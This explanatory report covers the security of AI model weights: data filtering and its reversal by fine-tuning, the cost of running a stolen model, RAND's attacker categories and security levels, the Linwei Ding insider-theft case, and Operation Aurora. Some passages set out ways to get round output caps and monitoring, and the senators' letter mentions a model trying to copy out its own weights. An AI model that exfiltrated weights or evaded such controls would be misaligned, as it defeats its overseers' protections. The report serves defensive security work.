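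Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for specialised protein-sequence models, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for developers of much larger models, although it was almost nothing for the smallest model.

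Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on a model of 254 million parameters. The approach resisted retraining better than strict filtering, but only for the first 150 steps. Maiwald and colleagues see an advantage in getting two models from one training run, one without the knowledge and one with it for trusted users. But someone could steal the complete version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database that only trusted customers can reach through the model. A thief would then have to steal the database as well, or assemble a substitute.

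Moonshot has tried data filtering at close to frontier scale. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still beat its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the scores. General coding skill, which Moonshot meant to keep, probably accounts for much of the remaining hacking ability.

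Outsiders don't know how much dangerous knowledge a stolen closed model would lack. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several frontier developers say they filter training data, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how well that worked. These companies also have customers in biology and computer security, which gives them a reason not to filter too much.

### Running a stolen model

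A thief who has the weights and the architecture still has to run the model. If it has a trillion parameters of one byte each, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the processors have to hold all of that in memory at once to answer at a useful speed. If each accelerator, a processor built for this kind of work, has 80 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs at least 13 of them.

The rent in the table assumes $4 an hour for each 80-gigabyte accelerator, the price Maiwald and colleagues use for an H100. The last column is for a newer accelerator with 288 gigabytes, which Glarou and Jaggi used in some experiments. All the counts are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

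| Parameters | Storage per parameter | File size | 80 GB accelerators | Rent per hour | 288 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | Half a byte | 60 GB | 1 | $4 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | One byte | 1 TB | 13 | $52 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | Half a byte | 500 GB | 7 | $28 | 2 |
| 3 trillion | One byte | 3 TB | 38 | $152 | 11 |
| 3 trillion | Half a byte | 1.5 TB | 19 | $76 | 6 |

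Accelerators usually come eight to a machine, so the thief would rent two machines for about $64 an hour, or $47,000 a month. A company or a state could easily afford that. An individual would struggle to pay it for long, but a weekend would cost only about $3,000.

Running the model is hard for a lone actor mainly because they have to write or adapt software for an architecture the developer never published, split the model across machines and get it to run properly. Renting the hardware also creates a customer record with a company that might notice how its machines are being used. Buying it avoids that, but would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the task easier, usually with some loss of quality, and accelerators with more memory help too. The hardware barrier is therefore likely to keep falling for a model of any given size, though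 the best models may also keep growing.

### Which thieves can defeat the safeguards

The premise that theft defeats every safeguard is close to true when the thief is a state or a large company. Such a thief can run the model, remove its refusals and hire specialists to supply any knowledge the developer left out. The missing knowledge might slow the thief down, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would stop them. A state with its own weapons scientists may not need much help with biology anyway, and could have more use for a model that is good at hacking.

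A well-funded criminal group is in nearly as strong a position if it wants the model for fraud or hacking. It can rent the hardware and hire the engineers, and material on hacking is much easier to find than expert biological data. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering leaves much of a model's hacking ability in place, even before anyone tries to restore it.

The premise that weight security is the linchpin of preventing misuse is weakest for a novice who wants a biological weapon and must work alone. This person would struggle to run the model and, without scientific training, could not easily judge which documents would restore the knowledge filtered out of its training data. Strict filtering might therefore still be effective even after the model's refusals had been removed.

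That protection lasts only while the novice works alone. If a more capable thief publishes the weights, other people can shrink the model, remove its refusals and host it, as hobbyists did with LLaMA within weeks. Nobody has shown that they would also restore hazardous biology knowledge to a filtered model, but only one group would need to do so and share the result.

In the earlier formula, refusals and outside filters reduce *r*, the share of harm that gets through while the weights are secure. Leaving knowledge out of training reduces *H*, the harm that unrestricted access could do, so some of the benefit remains after a theft. However, legitimate customers lose that knowledge too.

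## RAND's five security levels

A thief with money and engineers can remove most of the safeguards from a stolen model, so a developer has to decide which thieves to keep out and how much protection that takes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives companies and governments a shared way to discuss these decisions. It divides attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the category with the same number. It does not specify which level a particular model needs, because that depends on how dangerous the model is and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere.

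### Who might attack

The study's main evidence came from interviews with experts, 32 according to the methodology chapter and 31 according to the conclusion. Of the 32, eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations. Another six were government national security staff, six came from the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, official guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts of past attacks.

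With the experts' help, the team defined each category by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security skills | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Professional hacker looking for an easy target |
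| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an employee's access | Crime syndicate, well-funded terrorist group, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | Intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | Leading state pursuing one of its top priorities |

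The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear in two rows. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for the few operations they care about most. The budgets also understate a state's advantage, because a service can reuse the tools it has already built and the software flaws it has already found at little extra cost.

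Nevo and colleagues put insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates, even though a disgruntled researcher doesn't have a syndicate's ten people and million dollars. They group the two because a company has to invest about as much to stop insiders as to stop a syndicate. The defences against the two groups only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer

The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting nearer to the weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for such attacks whose details are secret.

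The experts then helped score how feasible each vector is for each kind of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (over 80%). They gave initial estimates, commented on the team's tentative scores and debated them in workshops. The table shows one example from each category.

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
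| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
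| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A score is the chance that one operation gets past the obstacle at an average technology company with SL1-type defences. Any real progress towards the weights counts as success, so the score is not the chance of stealing a model. A gang that scores 5 for social engineering will very probably trick somebody useful, but it may still face several more obstacles.

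The scores show how quickly attackers' options grow with their capability. A score of 4 or 5 means a chance of success above 60%. Amateurs have no attack vectors with such a score, OC2 attackers have two, OC3 attackers 13, OC4 attackers 18 and OC5 attackers 29. The largest increases come at OC3, which includes organised crime and insiders, and at OC5.

Some vectors matter only if a company wants to keep states out. The main text counts eight that score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, while the summary says "about a dozen". The printed scores give nine, or eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The other eight are:

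- deliberate backdoors in security products or standards
- model extraction, which reconstructs weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks, which read signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking open protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- placing a trained agent in a job at the company
- gaining leverage over the company itself, for example as an investor

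States have a particular advantage in the last two. Many employers look for similar things in a candidate, so a state can train agents before it chooses a target. An investor can propose a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, and the company may not realise it has let in an adversary.

A score of 1 still means a small chance of success. If ten criminal groups each independently tried something with a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall risk, but it still requires a level to cover a vector only when the score is above 1. "Only against states" is therefore a rule for setting priorities, and a company with many enemies might want to be stricter.

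### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a mainstream cloud provider and competent office security. Staff log in with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. The IT team normally installs updates within two weeks, and the system encrypts the weights and records who opened them. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at this level to buy standard products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws than fix existing ones.

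SL2 applies good industry practice throughout the company. The weights stay on servers, not laptops. Employees need a physical security key for sensitive work. The security team sends them fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training, and an outside firm tests the defenses by trying to break in.

These measures do little to hinder the people working on the model. The whole development team can still access the weights, and researchers can copy them to other servers that have the same protections. This broad access leaves the company exposed to its own staff. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

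### SL3: nobody reads the file

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already have an employee's access, know of a software flaw that the company doesn't, or understand the system better than its developers. It stores the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff cannot read them directly. Meta's arrangement for LLaMA, which put complete copies of the weights on researchers' own machines, would not have met this standard.

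People work with the model through narrow interfaces. Customers can send and receive text. Researchers can pass data through the model and fine-tune it without seeing the weights. Those who need more freedom can run their own code next to the weights, but with a cap on how much data comes out. Another option is a sealed room where engineers can do anything on machines with no outside connection, provided nobody carries a storage device in or out.

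Nevo and colleagues suggest limiting access to 100 people for work with capped output, 50 for the sealed room and 20 for making copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. Researchers also lose some of their usual tools, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internals often relies on full access to the weights.

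The output caps are less strict than they look. RAND suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would need 83 years. All 50 researchers together, or an intruder who controlled all their accounts, would need 20 months.

But a thief doesn't need the whole file. A copy with only 4 bits per weight works fairly well, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise companies to plan as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, a thief using the 50 accounts could get the model out in two months.

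The example also conflicts with RAND's suggestion that total output stay below 1% of the weights' size per year. Fifty gigabytes a month is 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte file. These figures are only illustrative, and a company could choose tighter ones, but a company that copied them would get much less protection than it expected.

### SL4: limits built into hardware

SL4 is designed to defend against attackers who have many zero-days and methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. At the most critical points, the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose machines to enforce its rules. It keeps the weights on physically separate equipment, which may be one server or a whole data centre. All traffic in and out passes through simple, specialised hardware that handles requests to the model and cannot run anything else.

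Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, also limits the output. RAND suggests capping total output at 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly 4.5 bytes of English text per token, the equipment could send out about 350 tokens a second, enough to serve seven customers at once at 50 tokens a second each.

Compressing the text would help, and a larger model would get a larger allowance. A company could also run many sets of equipment, each with its own limit, but an attacker who broke into several could take a different part of the file from each. Nevo and colleagues say more research is needed to set the right limit.

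SL4 also calls for confidential computing. A processor normally needs the weights in readable form while the model is running, so whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware. To keep the weights safe, that part must never release the decryption key, run only code that auditors have approved, output only the model's answers, and withstand physical tampering. In 2024, the versions for graphics processors did not meet the last requirement. RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production but feasible in the near term.

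At this level, staff can't bring phones or laptops near the protected equipment, and a change to the code that controls access to the weights waits at least 24 hours so that others can block it. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much outside code, so the company would have to secure it or write its own. The security team grows to about 100 people and can overrule product managers and researchers. The company also has to vet its investors. Nevo and colleagues suspect that standard cloud services could not meet the storage requirements.

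### SL5: isolated networks and eight layers

At SL5, training and most research on the weights take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people have to approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. For a 1-terabyte model, this is more than SL4's limit of 5% a year would allow. However, transfers are supposed to be rare, people review each one, and the storage devices used can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

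A model that serves customers can't be completely isolated, so RAND proposes protecting its weights with a new version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a secret key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left several design questions open, such as how the devices could exchange data quickly enough to run a large model together.

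A supervisor accompanies everyone who enters the protected area. Software and hardware must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. If the service breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait.

The higher levels also require more independent security layers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Testers test each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails.

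Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. But if there is also a 1% chance that something defeats every layer at once, such as a corrupt executive or a shared supplier, the total risk never falls below 1%, however many layers the company adds. Eight layers are therefore worth the expense only if they share few weaknesses.

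### Why one gap is enough

Nevo and colleagues stress that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because attackers can reach the weights by different routes. Excellent software security does little against an employee who takes a bribe or an attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

One of the study's examples is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which started on an employee's personal computer, where the security of LastPass's own systems could not prevent it. The attacker used a flaw in a media program, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

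Suppose there are three independent routes to the weights, each with a 30% chance of success. An attacker who can try all three has a 66% chance of getting in. Closing one completely lowers this to 51%, and any further spending on that route is wasted. Real attacks usually involve several steps, though, and different routes may share a step. A company gains more by strengthening a point that every attacker has to pass through than by closing routes one at a time. Central storage and narrow interfaces create such points, so a company has good reason to start on them early.

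### What the experts disputed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about spies, physical access and supply chains, where there is less academic research and fewer groups carry out attacks. Side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days were especially contentious.

They also mostly agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and research time, but if the second is right, a company could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights to a determined state.

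They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Nevo calculates that if each employee is 98% likely to be trustworthy, reducing access from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance of having at least one potential thief from 87% to 33%. That supports a large cut, but the risk also depends on what a dishonest employee can do. Narrow interfaces let more people work on the model without being able to copy it, which RAND thinks greatly eases the conflict between security and productivity.

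Nevo and colleagues describe a "heated debate" over output limits. Supporters thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while critics thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Which side is right probably depends largely on the system. A research cluster that rarely needs to send data out can work under a tight limit, but a service with millions of users would need one so loose that a thief might slowly send the weights out among the normal traffic.

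The measures that would most disrupt productivity and culture were among the most controversial. At least 14 of the interviewees worked for companies that would face this disruption, so they had a motive to object, but they were also best placed to know what its effects would be.

The experts overwhelmingly supported well-built basic security infrastructure, with confidential computing as the next strategic step. But they agreed more on which measures belonged in each level than on which mattered most, which is a practical problem for a company that can't implement every measure at once.

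### How reliable the levels are

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The main difficulty was protecting a model that must also communicate with customers over the internet. The summary gives five years as an example of how long the necessary measures might take. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on a conversation with Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav, singled out that estimate as especially worrying.

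Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent priorities, including limiting how many people can access the weights, making interfaces safer and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. They wrote that frontier AI organisations had not yet fully implemented these measures. Since the measures are central to SL3, the industry as a whole had probably not reached even that level in 2024.

All of this is based on expert judgement. *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND rejected opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack it was known to have used. Averaging is reasonable where experts roughly agree, as they did about the weaker attackers. It is less informative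 for OC5, where a middle score may reflect a view that hardly anyone held.

The study also did not test any laboratory's defences. Nobody built a system to the SL3 benchmark and gave ten professionals several months and $1 million to attack it. A large AI company could afford that experiment, and it would provide better evidence about SL3 than another round of interviews. Only a state could run a realistic OC5 test, with 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy weights without altering the original or alerting the owner, so the absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of security.

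If the scores are wrong, RAND thinks they may well be too low. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of them as likely to change quickly, including those for social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. As AI systems take over more of a hacker's work, a small group may be able to do what once took ten professionals, so a defence that was good enough in 2024 may no longer be.

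Lahav, who runs Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), had a commercial interest in one of the urgent recommendations, which was to hire advanced outside testers. The later research agenda by Gekker and colleagues also involves a commercial interest. Hiring outside testers is standard advice, though, and the SL2 and SL3 benchmarks would look odd without it.

Nevo and colleagues describe the benchmarks as rough guides, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company can reach the same goal with somewhat different measures, or adopt every listed measure and implement some of them badly. Nobody certifies companies at SL3, so a company's claim to be at that level may mean only that its own staff have compared its defences with a list. An outsider would learn more by asking which measures the company has in place and who has tested them.

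### How the levels became common vocabulary

The study's levels, such as SL3 and SL5, specify which attackers a system is meant to withstand, whereas "secure" could mean safe from a teenager or from a foreign intelligence service. AI companies have since used the levels in their security promises, and a later project aimed to turn SL5 into a standard. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has recorded Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary of the study, as part of its core readings audio series.

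In July 2026, RAND extended the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.). It kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 word for word, consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Six were new, including coaxing secrets out of someone in conversation and learning them from former employees. An idea that fits into a few sentences can leak in conversation, so limits on outgoing data protect it much less than they protect a terabyte of weights.

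The follow-up renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks its weights are the more likely target. A company that claims to be at "level 4" therefore has to specify whether it means weights or insights.

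## The Google engineer who copied AI secrets

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described the computing systems that Google uses to train and run AI models. The trade secrets in the charges against him include no model weights, and the material he took is closer to the know-how discussed in RAND's follow-up study. But the court papers show in unusual detail how an insider, a type of attacker that RAND ranks alongside crime syndicates, got past a large company's defences.

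### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. He began uploading files on 21 May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection.

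The government says he transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges group the trade secrets in those documents into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the machines and software built around them. Two cover its systems of graphics processors, and two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

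Nobody could run Gemini, Google's AI model, from the stolen documents. A competitor could have benefited from them but would still have had to build the computing systems and then train its own model.

### Two companies in China

Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The salary was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. One Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

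Ding seems to have been motivated by ordinary ambition. Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to a June 2026 order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy, without mentioning the 1,000 earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own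 computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he signed the statement.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his past activity and found a year's worth of uploads. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

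### The charges and the sentence

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government or its agents. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

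The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. On 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The timing of the evidence was part of the problem. The judge had said at a June hearing that evidence of Ding's intentions from September or October 2023 could hardly prove what he had intended that April, when the charged thefts ended.

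Prosecutors sought nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins's (2026) *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria said did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

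The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms on 19 October. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious". One of the firms, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, but prosecutors say Ding signed over 7% of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital.

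### If he had copied weights

Model weights would have been much harder to move the way Ding moved documents. If each of his 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, which is a guess, he uploaded about 1.4 gigabytes in just under a year. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take nearly 700 years to upload, and a copy compressed to a tenth of that size would take about 70.

A thief with a fast, unmonitored connection would not need to take so long. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours. The file's size therefore protects it only if the company limits outgoing data or notices large transfers in time to stop them.

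A thief who got a complete, usable copy of a model's weights would also have less reason to come back. Ding needed many documents, and Google first caught him when he took more, seven months after the earlier uploads had ended.

Arresting the thief would also achieve less if he had stolen a model. Ding still needed money, staff and chips to turn his documents into a working system, and his lawyers say Zhisuan is now defunct. A stolen model would need hardware too, but anyone he had given a copy to could run it even if he went to prison. Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads, which would have been ample time to pass on a copy.

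### What insider defences would have caught

Google had already restricted these documents to employees whose work related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so limiting access would not have stopped him from taking them. Weights are easier to restrict, since few engineers need to read them.

Requiring two people to approve each copy would be impractical for documents that engineers consult every day. It suits weights better, since there are few legitimate reasons to copy them. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance of at least one potential thief is 64%, but the chance of at least two is 26%, and those two would also have to find each other. However, the second person may approve a request as a favour. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did so because Ding asked him to, and may have known nothing about the theft.

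Interfaces that let people use a model without copying it, like those at RAND's SL3, depend less on anyone's honesty. A similar viewer for documents could have blocked Ding's copying and pasting. He could still have photographed the screen, but photographing a terabyte of weights would take hundreds of millions of pictures.

Google's monitoring recorded the uploads but did not stop them. The company logged file transfers, used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, and automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. Yet it found the first batch of uploads only by searching old records. Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that the August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a professional might have avoided detection for longer.

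To protect weights, monitoring has to add up small transfers over months and block them automatically. An alarm that goes off when someone uploads more than 1 gigabyte in a day would probably never have caught Ding, who averaged about 4 megabytes a day under the earlier assumption. A thief who stayed just below that limit could remove a 100-gigabyte compressed model in a little over three months.

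Vetting Ding when Google hired him would probably not have exposed him, since the thefts began three years later, but repeated checks had a better chance. His employment agreement barred competing outside work, and by April 2023 Rongshu's chief executive was introducing him to investors as the company's chief technology officer. A check on his outside business interests that spring might have exposed him before he founded Zhisuan, but too late to prevent most of the copying.

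### Screening by nationality

Ding was a Chinese national, and some politicians want to know whether AI companies should treat nationality as a risk in itself. On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked each company nine questions and requested answers by 26 May, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

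Several of the senators' questions would be useful whatever one thinks of nationality. The senators asked each company how it vets and monitors staff with privileged access, and how many people have such access to weights or closely related assets. They also asked whether it believes it can robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a theft or about a model that tried to copy out its own weights.

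Two questions in the letter directly concern nationality. The first is how many Chinese nationals the company employs and how many of them have privileged access to weights. The second is which roles, if any, the company closes to them. The letter does not demand a ban, though a company could easily take the second question as encouragement to adopt one.

The senators' better argument is about coercion. They cite an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that those with family or money in mainland China are especially easy to pressure. This argument does not assume that Chinese staff are disloyal, since an honest employee could face threats against a parent.

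The letter also cites Ding's conviction and says he was motivated by Chinese national policies. Four months later, the judge acquitted Ding of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding remains an example of an insider who stole for a business in China, but his case is weak evidence for the state pressure the senators describe.

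One objection to screening by nationality is that it discriminates. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, and that he later rejected Ding's claim that they had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. In an earlier case, a judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA about research grants. Hu's lawyer told Times Higher Education (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*) that the FBI had been looking for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime".

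A company that closes jobs to Chinese nationals would also lose capable researchers, some of whom might go to work for its competitors in China. It might learn less about real threats, because an employee who is being pressured has little reason to report it if doing so would probably cost them their job.

Screening by nationality also misses other insiders. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits from his employer, an American defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Chenguang Gong, who was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing military sensor technology, held both American and Chinese citizenship, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Even Ding had been a lawful permanent resident of the United States since 2021, as Mint's *500 secret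 AI files and a China startup* notes, so a rule that exempted permanent residents would have missed him throughout the thefts.

The effect of a ban on theft depends on how much more likely Chinese nationals are than their colleagues to steal or to give in to pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 people with access to a model's weights are Chinese nationals, and that 0.5% of them would steal the weights, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Barring all 100 would reduce the expected number of thieves by 36%. If the figure for Chinese nationals were 5%, the reduction would be 85%, but 95 of the 100 people barred would not have stolen the weights.

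The senators' letter gives reasons to think there is a difference but doesn't estimate its size. Any benefit would also shrink over time, because an intelligence service that could no longer recruit Chinese nationals could bribe or threaten someone else. Cutting access from 1,000 people to the 50 who need it would reduce the expected number of thieves by about 95% on either assumption, provided those 50 were typical of the staff. Companies can also ask everyone with access about outside work, debts and pressure from abroad, which would address the risk of coercion without treating nationality as evidence.

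## Theft by states: the record and the expectation

Ding's case is poor evidence of what a state can take from a technology company when it tries, because prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help China's government. Operation Aurora, a campaign of break-ins in late 2009, is better evidence. Its targets included Google, where the intruders reached one of the company's most sensitive stores of source code.

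### Operation Aurora

On 12 January 2010, Google's *A new approach to China*, a statement by its chief legal officer David Drummond, disclosed that intruders had stolen the company's intellectual property in an attack "originating from China". Google had detected the attack in mid-December and found that at least twenty other large companies were also targets. It believed a main aim was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

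Google did not specify what intellectual property it had lost. Three months later, a person with direct knowledge of the investigation told The New York Times that it included the source code of Gaia, the password system for almost all of Google's web services. According to Markoff (2010), in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, the theft began with an instant message to an employee in China, who clicked a link to a malicious website. The intruders used that employee's computer to get into those of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then took control of the repository where the team kept its code. They seemed to know the developers' names, perhaps from an internal staff directory they had also reached. The theft took less than two days. The intruders sent the code to computers owned by a web-hosting firm in Texas, and it is not known where it went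 next.

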